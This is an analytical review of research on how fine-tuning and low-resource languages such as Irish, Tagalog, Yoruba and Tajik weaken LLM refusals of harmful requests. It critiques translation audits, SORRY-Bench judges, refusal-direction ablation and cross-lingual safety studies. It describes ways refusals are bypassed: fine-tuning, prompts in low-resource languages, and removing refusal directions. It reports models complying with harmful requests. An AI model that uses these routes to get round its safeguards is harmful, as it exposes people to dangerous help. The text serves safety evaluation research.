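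The rise in the Llama models is harder to explain. Perplexity on English text fell slightly after a single pass in any language, so the rise wasn't part of a general breakdown. Perhaps Llama was better at Irish to begin with, so faulty examples could do it more harm. *Qomhrá* (McInerney, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which built a bilingual Irish and English model and compared it with several others, gives this some support. When choosing the right pronoun for an Irish sentence from three options, Llama-3.1-8B was correct 59% of the time and the base version of Qwen3-8B 44%, where guessing would give 33%. Llama also did better on the other four Irish tests, including translation in both directions. But these models are larger than the ones Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned on Irish, and McInerney and colleagues did not test Gemma.

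Irish perplexity fell in all four Gemma and Qwen models, but only for Gemma-3-1B did the Irish version differ in compliance from the other fine-tuned versions. Whatever lowered Irish perplexity was therefore not enough to cause that difference.

### A separate path on the map of drift

Hawkins and colleagues report that the Irish models followed "distinct trajectories" on their two-dimensional map of how the refusal direction had moved, but they don't quantify the difference. The models fine-tuned on English were also separate from the rest, even though English was the only language that needed no translation. An unusual position on the map is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bad data.

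Related languages tend to appear close together on the map, and Irish is the only Celtic language in the study, so it might appear apart from the others even with flawless examples. The map also doesn't match the compliance results. Hawkins and colleagues describe the separate path as a feature of the Irish models in general, whereas the exception in compliance occurred in Gemma-3-1B.

### What native speakers found in the translations

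Hawkins and colleagues checked the training text by asking a native speaker of each language to review a random 10% of the 1,000 translated examples. Each example had an instruction, an optional input (such as a passage to summarise) and a response. Reviewers marked an example as accurate if every part kept its meaning, partly accurate if it had only small errors, such as a few words left in English, and inaccurate if the meaning of any part was wrong.

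| Language | Inaccurate | Partly accurate | Accurate | Resource level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 17% | 26% | 57% | 2 |
| Tagalog | 2% | 39% | 59% | 3 |
| Spanish | 1% | 27% | 72% | 5 |
| Greek | 2% | 22% | 76% | 3 |
| Hindi | 1% | 20% | 79% | 4 |
| Danish | 2% | 17% | 81% | 3 |
| Portuguese | 1% | 13% | 86% | 4 |
| Chinese | 1% | 12% | 87% | 5 |

The Irish reviewer found 17 inaccurate examples in a sample of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 26% for the share of inaccurate examples in the whole dataset. For a language with 2 inaccurate examples in 100, the interval is about 0.6% to 7%. The two intervals do not overlap, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain why the Irish data looks worse.

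These intervals do not cover differences between reviewers. The reviewers met to agree on a common approach, but each language's ratings still depend on how strict its one reviewer was. Spanish, for example, scored below Danish for full accuracy, although Gemini was surely trained on far more Spanish. The Spanish reviewer may have been stricter.

The audit also doesn't separate wrong instructions from wrong responses, and the two could affect training differently. A mistranslated response trains the model to write something wrong. If the instruction is mistranslated but the response is good, the model learns to write good Irish that doesn't answer the question.

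Translation errors on this scale may not be enough to cancel the rise in compliance. If the inaccurate examples had no effect, Gemma-3-1B would still have had about 740 to 890 others to learn from, and its compliance should have risen, though somewhat less than in other languages. Guo and colleagues' results with 100 and 5,000 examples suggest that the effect of LoRA does not grow in proportion to the number of examples. Even so, the inaccurate examples would probably have to counteract the others for translation errors to be the whole explanation.

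### Tagalog had as many faults but fewer serious ones

Tagalog is the most useful comparison. In samples of 100 examples per language, 59% of the Tagalog examples were fully accurate, nearly the same as the 57% for Irish. Yet Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose steeply after fine-tuning on Tagalog, so small errors in about two-fifths of the examples evidently did not prevent the rise.

If translation quality explains the Irish exception, the more likely cause is errors of meaning, which were common only in Irish. A few untranslated words leave most of an answer intact, so it still fits its question. An error of meaning can make the answer no longer fit, which trains the model to give answers that do not follow from the request.

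Comparing only Irish and Tagalog cannot establish what caused the result, because the languages differ in other ways too. Irish is at resource level 2 and Tagalog at level 3, so the models may have been trained on less Irish than Tagalog before fine-tuning. The result could have come from limited exposure to Irish, from errors, or from both.

The contrast in errors also depends heavily on the judgement of two reviewers, one for each language. They rated similar shares of the examples as less than fully accurate, 43% for Irish and 41% for Tagalog. But they rated 17% of the Irish examples as inaccurate, rather than partly accurate, compared with 2% of the Tagalog ones. A stricter reviewer for Irish could have produced some of that gap, although the two standards would have to be very different to explain all of it. Having the same people rate both languages is hardly practical, but a second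 reviewer for each would show how much the ratings vary.

Hawkins and colleagues note that accuracy in the other languages was not clearly related to the effects on refusals. This is some evidence against small errors having a large role, since their frequency ranged from 12% to 39% in those languages. It is almost no evidence about plain errors, because only 1 or 2% of the examples in each of those languages were inaccurate.

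### The languages did not get equal care

Hindi got a second, more careful translation, but Irish did not. Gemini's new instructions for Hindi were to write for someone who knew no English. They included an example for "horizontal": a common Hindi word to use, a formal one to avoid, and a transliterated English one to avoid even more strictly.

The audit figures for Hindi (79% accurate, 1% inaccurate) presumably describe the text after the researchers improved it, whereas the Irish figures describe what Gemini produced without that extra work. The two languages' scores therefore depend on the researchers' work as well as Gemini's ability.

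A better instruction might not have helped as much with Irish. Gemini was evidently able to use everyday Hindi words but had to be told to. The errors of meaning in Irish may have come from Gemini's limited ability in the language, which no instruction can fix.

A better translator might have helped more. McInerney and colleagues gave six commercial models Irish text from parliament and Wikipedia and asked each to write a question and answer in Irish. A native speaker ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that Hawkins and colleagues used, fifth. A fluent second-language speaker ranked them first and fourth. The rankings are based on 120 judgements from each person and cover writing in Irish, not translation into it. They still suggest that a stronger model for Irish was available from the same company.

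McInerney and colleagues also used three language models to judge the answers, and the models' combined ranking put GPT-5 first. Automatic checks may therefore be a poor substitute for native speakers in finding bad Irish.

*Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025) examines words that ChatGPT 4.0 and its smaller Mini version invented when translating two technology articles and a talk about synthetic life into Irish. ChatGPT 4.0 invented 0.86 nouns and verbs per 1,000 tokens, and Mini invented 2.14. One invented verb was *tendeann*, the English "tend" with a correct Irish ending. Six of the ten invented verbs followed the rules of Irish grammar, so a reader without good Irish could easily mistake them for real words.

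We can't tell from this study how many invented words are in Hawkins and colleagues' dataset. Castilho and colleagues chose technical texts because general news had produced no invented words in a pilot test, and everyday questions may be closer to news. But the difference between the two versions suggests that using a smaller, cheaper translation model can reduce the quality of the Irish more than one would expect from its English.

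### How far the data explanation goes

Hawkins and colleagues are mostly cautious about the cause. They write that the poor translations "could explain the low scores" of the Irish-tuned models, and that the separate path on the map may come from both the low quality of the data and Irish being a low-resource language. They also note as a limitation that unreliable automatic translation makes it difficult to fully separate a model's behaviour from the quality of its data.

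In that discussion, Hawkins and colleagues also make the stronger claim that their analysis indicates data quality can affect changes in refusals. Their experiments do not establish this, because they never trained a model on good and bad versions of the same Irish examples. Their evidence is that a single language, Irish, had both the worst translations and an unusual result.

The models' limited knowledge of Irish is a serious alternative explanation. Hawkins and colleagues count Irish among the languages that all three model families support, but McGiff, Tran and colleagues (2025) write in *Irish-BLiMP* that, to their knowledge, no leading multilingual model explicitly supports it. They built a test of 1,020 pairs of Irish sentences, each with one correct sentence and one containing a single grammatical error. Fluent speakers picked the correct sentence 90.1% of the time and GPT-5 did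 so 73.5% of the time. Open models, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, did little better than guessing.

If the largest Gemma-3 model has trouble with Irish grammar, the 1-billion version probably does too. But the grammar test may understate open models' ability in Irish, because it scores them on choosing the letter A or B. Llama and Qwen both scored above chance on McInerney and colleagues' pronoun test, which compares the probabilities of whole sentences.

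*SemiAdapt and SemiLoRA* (2025), a study of translation into Irish, cites an estimate that only 59% of the Irish text in the mC4 web collection is correct, natural language. A model may therefore have learned faulty Irish before fine-tuning. Those faults would count towards the language effect because they would be present however good the fine-tuning examples were.

### Other models trained on Irish

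Other Irish projects show that translated examples need not ruin a model, but they did not measure refusals. McInerney and colleagues further pretrained Qwen3-8B on 3.3 billion characters of text, about three-quarters of it Irish, then used LoRA to fine-tune it on a version of Dolly that Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated into Irish. Hawkins and colleagues also modelled their examples on Dolly, and the learning rate multiplied by the LoRA factor is 4 × 10⁻⁴ for both teams.

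Performance did not collapse after fine-tuning. Accuracy on the pronoun test went from 86% to 88%, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Irish stayed at about 68%. Scores for translation into Irish roughly tripled from a very low level, partly because the model learned to stop after answering. But the model had been trained on far more Irish before fine-tuning than Gemma-3-1B had, so the better translations in the fine-tuning data may not be why it avoided a collapse.

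An earlier Irish model, *UCCIX* (2024), was also further pretrained on Irish and then instruction-tuned. McInerney and colleagues report that its English got worse, which they attribute to English making up only about 1% of its training text. Hawkins and colleagues' much shorter Irish training did not raise English perplexity, so a similar loss of English is unlikely to explain Gemma-3-1B's unusual result.

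McInerney and colleagues also produced data that could be used to test, almost directly, whether training-data quality affects refusals. For each of 1,000 instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one good Irish answer and one deliberately bad one. The native speaker reviewed 91 pairs and preferred the answer intended to be good in 90. Fine-tuning one copy of a model on the good answers and another on the bad ones would keep the language and instructions the same. But the researchers had asked for the bad answers to be unhelpful, awkward and inaccurate, so a difference in refusals could come from the content of the answers as well as the quality of their Irish.

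## Could faulty measurement or a broken model explain the pattern?

Some of the differences between languages may have little to do with refusal. A scoring method could misclassify Irish answers more often than Spanish ones. A model damaged by fine-tuning could also fail to help with a harmful request because it can no longer help with anything. These problems may explain much of what happened to the Qwen models and many of the smaller differences. They are a poor explanation for Gemma-3-1B's unusual result with Irish, which also appeared when the model was tested in English.

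### Scoring an answer required another translation

In the local-language evaluation, NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, translated each answer into English. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, which SORRY-Bench's developers had trained as a judge, then marked the translated answer as compliant or not. Hawkins and colleagues reviewed 100 of these translations in each language and counted a translation as accurate if it kept the meaning of the original answer.

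| Language | Accurate back-translations |
|---|---|
| Irish | 74% |
| Tagalog | 74% |
| Chinese | 91% |
| Greek | 92% |
| Spanish | 92% |
| Portuguese | 94% |
| Danish | 95% |
| Hindi | 99% |

The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 82% for Irish and Tagalog and about 84% to 95% for Chinese, the next lowest. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Hawkins and colleagues don't expect translation errors to change the results much, because a rough translation is usually enough to tell whether an answer complies. This is plausible for a plain refusal, which should still be recognizable in a clumsy translation. They checked whether the translations kept the original meaning, but didn't report how often an error changed the judge's verdict.

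Two of their results support them. First, Tagalog back-translations were no more accurate than Irish ones, yet Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose steeply in Tagalog, so translation errors at this rate need not hide a steep rise. Second, Irish was also the exception when Gemma-3-1B was tested in English, where answers needed no translation except in the rare cases when a model replied in its fine-tuning language.

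### How much a judge's errors can hide

Suppose that a model truly complies with a share p of harmful requests. The judge catches a share s of the compliant answers and correctly clears a share c of the others. Then

measured rate = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

A hypothetical judge that correctly labels 85% of compliant answers and 95% of the others would report a true compliance rate of 30% as 0.85 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 29%, and a true rate of 60% as 53%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1 (0.8 here), where s and c are the shares of compliant and other answers that the judge labels correctly.

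Real error rates are available for the judge that Hawkins and colleagues used. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) had six people label 7,040 answers and reserved 4,400 of these to test possible judges. The table gives the results for four of those judges and the invented one. The last two columns apply the formula to the same invented true rates.

| Judge | Compliant answers caught | Other answers cleared | Score if the true rate is 30% | Score if the true rate is 60% |
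|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 85% | 95% | 29.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B trained as a judge | 93.4% | 91.1% | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 79.6% | 96.5% | 26.3% | 49.2% |
| WildGuard, a general safety classifier | 97.7% | 73.8% | 47.7% | 69.1% |
| Keyword matching | 65.9% | 74.5% | 37.6% | 49.7% |

The same set of answers could therefore score from 26% to 48% depending on the judge. The trained Mistral judge preserves differences best, but its published error rates don't include the extra errors caused by translating Irish.

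Under a pessimistic assumption, the judge would mistake every mistranslated compliant answer for a refusal. It would then recognize only 69% of compliant answers (74% of the usual 93.4%), and a true gap of 30 points would shrink to 18. The loss could be greater if refusals are easier to translate than long, compliant answers. If half of the answers were refusals and all of those were translated accurately, only 48% of the compliant answers would have been, and the gap would shrink to 11 points. Poor back-translation could therefore hide much of a rise in Irish compliance, though probably not all of it.

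Hawkins and colleagues compared languages using before-and-after ratios, which are less sensitive to missed answers. If a judge misses the same share both times, the misses cancel out. False alarms don't cancel out, but they lower the ratio only modestly. A true doubling from 20% to 40% would appear as a ratio of about 1.7 with the Mistral judge's published error rates and about 1.6 with the first pessimistic assumption for Irish. Judge errors of this kind are therefore unlikely to explain much of the tendency for compliance to rise more in higher-resource languages.

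The calculation is valid only if the judge is equally accurate before and after fine-tuning, which it may not be. Suppose a model's true compliance rate stays at 40%, but fine-tuning makes its answers harder to translate, so the judge correctly labels 70% of the compliant answers instead of 90%. If the judge still correctly labels 95% of the non-compliant answers, the measured compliance rate falls from 39% to 31%.

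There is evidence that the Mistral judge's error rates vary. If it always raised false alarms on 8.9% of non-compliant answers, as in its published test, no model could score much below 8.9%. But Qwen3-0.6B scored 4.8% in Hindi after fine-tuning, so the judge must have raised false alarms less often on those answers. This means that plugging the published error rates into the formula can't correct the study's results. To correct them, someone would need to label a sample of the original answers in each language, both before and after fine-tuning.

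### Few researchers test judges in low-resource languages

Such checks are uncommon. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Of 650 papers that mention using a language model as a judge, only 33 use one to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and four of those concern safety or toxicity. According to the survey, researchers often trust these judges without adequate human checks.

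Existing tests give mixed results. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three large models judged whether answers complied with requests for misinformation. They agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but their accuracy was notably lower and more variable in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 95 of 100 answers are refusals, a judge that labels every answer a refusal agrees with people 95% of the time but misses every compliant answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) identifies this problem in its own results. Cohen's kappa corrects for the problem by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

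By this measure, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports good agreement between a model and native speakers on whether answers were safe: 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali, and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a lower average of 0.63 across languages, based on 3,000 answers that 18 bilingual annotators labelled. Its judge, GPT-4o, had to choose between safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, which is harder than a yes-or-no decision, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Hindi result in particular is weak evidence about Irish, because Hindi had the most accurate back-translations in Hawkins and colleagues' study.

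### "Did not refuse" and "fulfilled the request" can give opposite rankings

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for answers that neither help nor refuse. *SORRY-Bench* counts an answer as compliance only if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request. It counts everything else, including nonsense, as a refusal. Ivanova counts nonsense as compliance because it isn't a refusal. The table shows what each rule implies, as well as what follows from the simpler method of searching for English phrases such as "I'm sorry".

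| Answer | Fulfilled the request? | Did not refuse? | No English refusal phrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled words | Not compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| The request repeated back | Not compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| An evasive or irrelevant reply | Not compliant | Depends on whether evasion counts as refusal | Usually compliant |
| A refusal in Irish | Not compliant | Not compliant | Compliant |
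| An apology followed by instructions | Compliant | Depends on how the judge treats the apology | Not compliant |
| Useful help in the wrong language | Compliant, if the judge understands it | Compliant | Compliant |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A fulfils 40 and refuses 60. Model B, which fine-tuning has damaged, fulfils 10, refuses 20 and answers 70 with garbled words. Model A looks worse if the score counts fulfilled requests (40% against 10%), but model B looks worse if it counts every request not refused (80% against 40%).

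Studies that use the same requests can still score the answers by different rules. The judge prompt in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also scores answers to SORRY-Bench, but it counts a low-quality answer as compliance if the model attempts the task. A muddled attempt that gives no real help could therefore be counted as a refusal under the original rule and as compliance under this one.

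*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark in 12 languages, checks only whether a model refuses the most severe requests. A garbled answer to one of these would probably count against the model, whereas in SORRY-Bench it would count in the model's favour. The requests themselves can also be faulty. In samples of 500, Ning and colleagues found errors in 71% of machine translations into Bengali and 36% of those into Malay. Revision by a language model and human reviewers reduced these figures to 12% and 3%. Hawkins and colleagues' local-language requests should be less of a problem, since native speakers checked all of them.

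Judges also don't always follow their own rules. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for insults to use against a relative, it replied with a rambling prediction about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge marked this as fulfilling the request. Some of a broken model's nonsense may therefore be scored as compliance, although the rule should count it as refusal.

### A broken model can look safe

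When a benchmark counts nonsense as refusal, a model that loses the ability to answer appears safer. In *SORRY-Bench*, for example, Mistral-7B-Instruct fulfilled 67% of the harmful requests in plain English but almost none of the same requests in a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. Most of the models tested couldn't follow encoded requests and often produced nonsense, so their failure to fulfill these requests didn't reflect greater caution.

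Fine-tuning can produce the same illusion, which is why researchers also need to test ordinary requests. As a rough approximation,

compliance with harmful requests = share of requests the model can answer × share of harmful requests it is willing to answer

A model has little reason to refuse ordinary requests, so its compliance with them is an estimate of the share of requests it is able to answer. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers compliance with harmful requests from 80% to 42%, and with ordinary requests from 95% to 50%. Dividing the harmful rate by the ordinary rate gives a willingness of 84% both before and after. Compliance with harmful requests has nearly halved, but only because the model answers fewer requests of any kind. If ordinary compliance had stayed at 95%, willingness would have fallen to 44%, meaning the model had become more likely to refuse harmful requests.

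Hawkins and colleagues ran this control with ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and the same Mistral judge. Qwen3-0.6B complied less with both ordinary and harmful requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the model may have been collapsing. Its lower compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning strengthened its refusals. Qwen3-4B showed a similar trend after fine-tuning in Irish, Spanish and Portuguese. Poor translation can't be the common cause, since only 1% of the Spanish and Portuguese training examples were inaccurate.

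A loss of general ability doesn't explain the results in every model. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with ordinary requests hardly changed, whichever language was used for fine-tuning. It could still answer questions in English after Irish fine-tuning, so damage to that ability can't explain why its compliance with harmful English requests didn't rise. In Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with ordinary requests fell as compliance with harmful ones rose, so the harmful compliance rate may understate how much fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals.

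Longer training makes the model more likely to break down. After five passes over the data, the compliance rate was often zero, and a developer who saw only that number might mistake it for perfect safety.

The control alone can't separate excessive caution from nonsense, because a model that has started refusing innocent questions also complies less with ordinary requests. Someone has to read the answers to tell which has happened. The reported control also covers only English requests. A model could answer those well but write nonsense in Irish, so ruling out breakdown in the local-language evaluation would require testing ordinary requests in each local language too.

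### Scores also vary from run to run

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on English data with five random seeds per setup, saved a version after each of five passes through the data, and tested all 150 saved versions on SORRY-Bench.

In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes scored from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single model repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model responded to the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students by scolding the user in one run and writing racist remarks in another.

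Test settings also affect the results. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Fine-tuned Llama models scored higher on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but temperature made no clear difference for Mistral. *SORRY-Bench* reports that leaving out the special markers that normally surround a user's message raised compliance by 7 to 30 points in Llama-2 and Gemma models but barely affected Llama-3 models.

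Hawkins and colleagues also tested at a temperature of 0.7, and averaging three seeds removes only part of the noise. Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case had a nine-point range across five runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about four points. With that much variation, two averages of three runs could easily differ by up to six points by chance. This is a rough upper estimate because it uses the most extreme case.

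Many of the smaller differences between languages fall within that margin. Gemma-3-1B's English compliance rose by 35 points after English fine-tuning and 47 points after Hindi fine-tuning, both far outside the margin. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain why the same model showed no steep rise after Irish fine-tuning.

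## Does a model refuse less in a low-resource language before any fine-tuning?

Chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters usually refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, even before fine-tuning. This difference is part of the language effect, since no new training text is involved. But the small models in Hawkins and colleagues' study usually complied less in other languages than in English before fine-tuning. These results probably conflict because models differ in how well they understand each language and researchers differ in how they score answers that make no sense.

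### From 4.9% in English to 92% in Tajik

Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, on 572 harmful requests. Wang and colleagues had machine-translated the requests into 13 languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, and Ivanova added versions in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. She used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals.

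| Language | Resource level | Compliance rate | Compliance after strengthening the English refusal direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

With 572 requests, chance adds or removes at most about four percentage points, so most of these gaps are real differences in the scores. But they may not reflect differences in harmful help, because Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance. For Belarusian she also gives an attack success rate of 16%, which suggests about a third of the "compliant" answers weren't harmful. That share could well be higher in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model is more likely to write nonsense.

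Wang and colleagues had already found a similar gap in three other models. Compliance in Yoruba was 82.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56.6% for Gemma-2-9B, while none of the three exceeded 10% in English. But scarcity of text doesn't explain all of their results. Llama complied with 25.0% of requests in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean but only 9.1% in Polish, although Japanese is at level 5 and Korean and Polish are both at level 4. Qwen and Gemma also complied more in Japanese and Korean than in Polish.

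### What the silhouette score measures

The last column of the table shows how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests internally. Take one request, and let *a* be the average distance between its internal state and those of the other requests in its own group, harmful or harmless. Let *b* be its average distance from the requests in the other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

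and the silhouette score for a language is the average over all requests. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. If *a* is 9 and *b* is 10, the score is 0.1. The English score of 0.356 therefore means, roughly, that requests are a third closer to their own group than to the other one. In Bashkir they are only about 5% closer.

The model may comply with harmful requests in Bashkir because it can't tell them from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues make this argument about non-English languages in general, but their separation scores don't fit it well. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.317 versus 0.218), yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though that group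 is poorly separated from the harmless one.

Bad translation could also lower the score. A harmful request that loses its meaning in Bashkir may no longer be harmful, so answering it would not be a safety failure. Ivanova is least sure of her Bashkir translations, and Bashkir has the lowest score.

### Is there one refusal direction for all languages?

Wang and colleagues claim that the refusal direction (the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests) is nearly the same in every "safety-aligned" language, meaning one where the model already refuses reliably. When they removed the English direction, compliance with harmful requests rose steeply in all the languages they tested. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance, typically to around 90% or higher.

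The restriction to safety-aligned languages leaves out the languages in which refusals are weakest. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study, and Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Ivanova set out to test whether they do.

The English direction affected all three languages Ivanova added. Removing it raised compliance to at least 97.7% in each, so even the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik depended on it. Strengthening it lowered compliance from 24.7% to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova takes the weaker effect in these two languages as a sign that the direction has limited power over languages the model barely knows, but it still turned more than half of the compliant answers in both into refusals.

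Arditi and colleagues found in English that strengthening the direction enough makes a model refuse harmless requests as well, so those new refusals don't show that the model had recognised any harm. A useful control would be to strengthen the direction by the same amount on harmless Tajik requests and count the refusals.

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests had much less effect. To compare languages with different starting points, Ivanova calculated how much of the possible rise in compliance each removal achieved:

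Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Removing the Bashkir direction hardly changed English compliance, which went from 4.9% to 5.9%. In Bashkir, compliance fell from 87.9% to 72.2%, although removing a refusal direction should raise it. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusals in any language she tested.

That claim is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, where the increase was 63% of the maximum possible. It had no effect in Tajik, where compliance was already 92% and had little room to rise.

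A direction from such a language might also be noisy because it is averaged over too few examples. Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model seemed inclined to refuse. If a model refuses 8% of Tajik requests, few will pass that filter.

Comparing directions at a single layer can also miss a similarity at other layers. At layer 30, where Ivanova compared the directions, the Bashkir one was almost at right angles to the English one. The two were most alike at around layers 35 to 40, while Tajik was closest to English at layers 20 to 25.

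All of these tests used one model. They support a narrower version of the universal claim, that the English direction influences refusals in every language tested, but less strongly in languages where the model already rarely refuses.

### Can a model register harm and still comply?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) that models often represent a request in a low-resource language as harmful but don't refuse it. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public web scrape, instead of by resource level.

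On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Gemma refused the most in this group, at 70.3%, compared with 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen.

Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages, in much the same way as a refusal direction. They scored each request's harmfulness by its position along this direction. They measured separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the lowest.

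Two groups can have a high AUC and a low silhouette score if they differ clearly along one direction but overlap in most others. The AUC uses only that one direction, whereas the silhouette score uses distance across thousands of dimensions, most of which are unrelated to harm.

However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower harmfulness scores overall. Suppose a model refuses anything scoring above 5. If harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, the model will refuse most of the English ones and few of the Yoruba ones, even if harmless Yoruba requests average 0 and hardly overlap with the harmful ones. In line with this, Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals by adding the direction to the model's internal state, but they had to add more of it for low-resource languages, and the model still answered some requests.

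One weakness is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. The harmless ones are everyday instructions, so a direction that only tracks alarming topics or words would separate the two groups almost as well. A model may detect the Yoruba word for "bomb" but not what the user wants to do with one. Harmless requests that contain alarming words would be a harder test.

### Two studies of African languages

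Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a much bleaker conclusion. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful requests and rewrote them to suit local culture. The paper's text doesn't give the number of requests in each language.

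For each language and model, Oppong and colleagues computed the local difference between harmful and harmless requests, and then measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

retained share = (r_English · r_local) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The share is 100% if the two directions are identical, 0% if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. It was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six for the literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests to suit local culture made little difference.

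These figures probably understate how much carries over from English. The harmless English requests came from a dataset about prompt safety, the harmless Twi text from a collection of translated sentences, and the harmless text in the other three languages from general instruction datasets. The local directions therefore reflect differences between sources as well as the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Oppong and colleagues also took all their main measurements at layer 16.

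Amharic in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a retained share of −7.4%, which means that harmful Amharic requests lie slightly further towards the harmless end of the English direction than harmless ones do. Aziz and colleagues found the reverse in the same model and language. They used translations of the same requests in every language, averaged over ten languages to get their direction, and measured at layer 10 because removing the direction there reduced refusals most. Their set-up is better suited to showing whether a signal carries over between languages.

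Oppong and colleagues also calculated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase in English or the local language, and the average was about 1%. They give no matching figure for English requests, so it is hard to tell how much language contributes to the low average. A model that refused in other words, or in French, would also score low. When Qwen received a Twi request for an offensive joke, it apologised in French and wrote that the question seemed to be in Wolof.

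Native speakers found that many of the answers were repetitive, garbled or in the wrong language. Oppong and colleagues nevertheless cite one Swahili answer from Mistral, in which the model offers to find a buyer for stolen goods, as proof that it understood the request and failed to refuse it. Their note beside that example describes the model's understanding as limited.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 14 harmful requests in each of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The model refused about 90% of the English requests. Faruna defines the share of refusals lost in another language as

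loss = 1 − (local refusal rate / English refusal rate)

but the published losses are simply the English rate minus the local rate. The last column of the table applies the formula as stated.

| Language | Refusal rate | Published loss | Loss by the stated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

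The slip makes the losses look smaller, but other choices in the test probably exaggerate them. The English requests were blunt, such as how to kill someone without getting caught, while the local-language ones presented the same aim as folklore, history or drama. Faruna writes that the model also refused most English requests framed this way, but gives no figures. The scoring detected refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would usually count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance.

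Fourteen requests are too few to rank the four languages reliably. The 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 61% for five refusals out of 14, and about 33% to 79% for eight. The drop from English is too big to be chance, but language is only one of its possible causes.

### Why did the smaller models comply less?

Before fine-tuning, the smallest model from each family in Hawkins and colleagues' study complied less often in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, in some cases about half as often.

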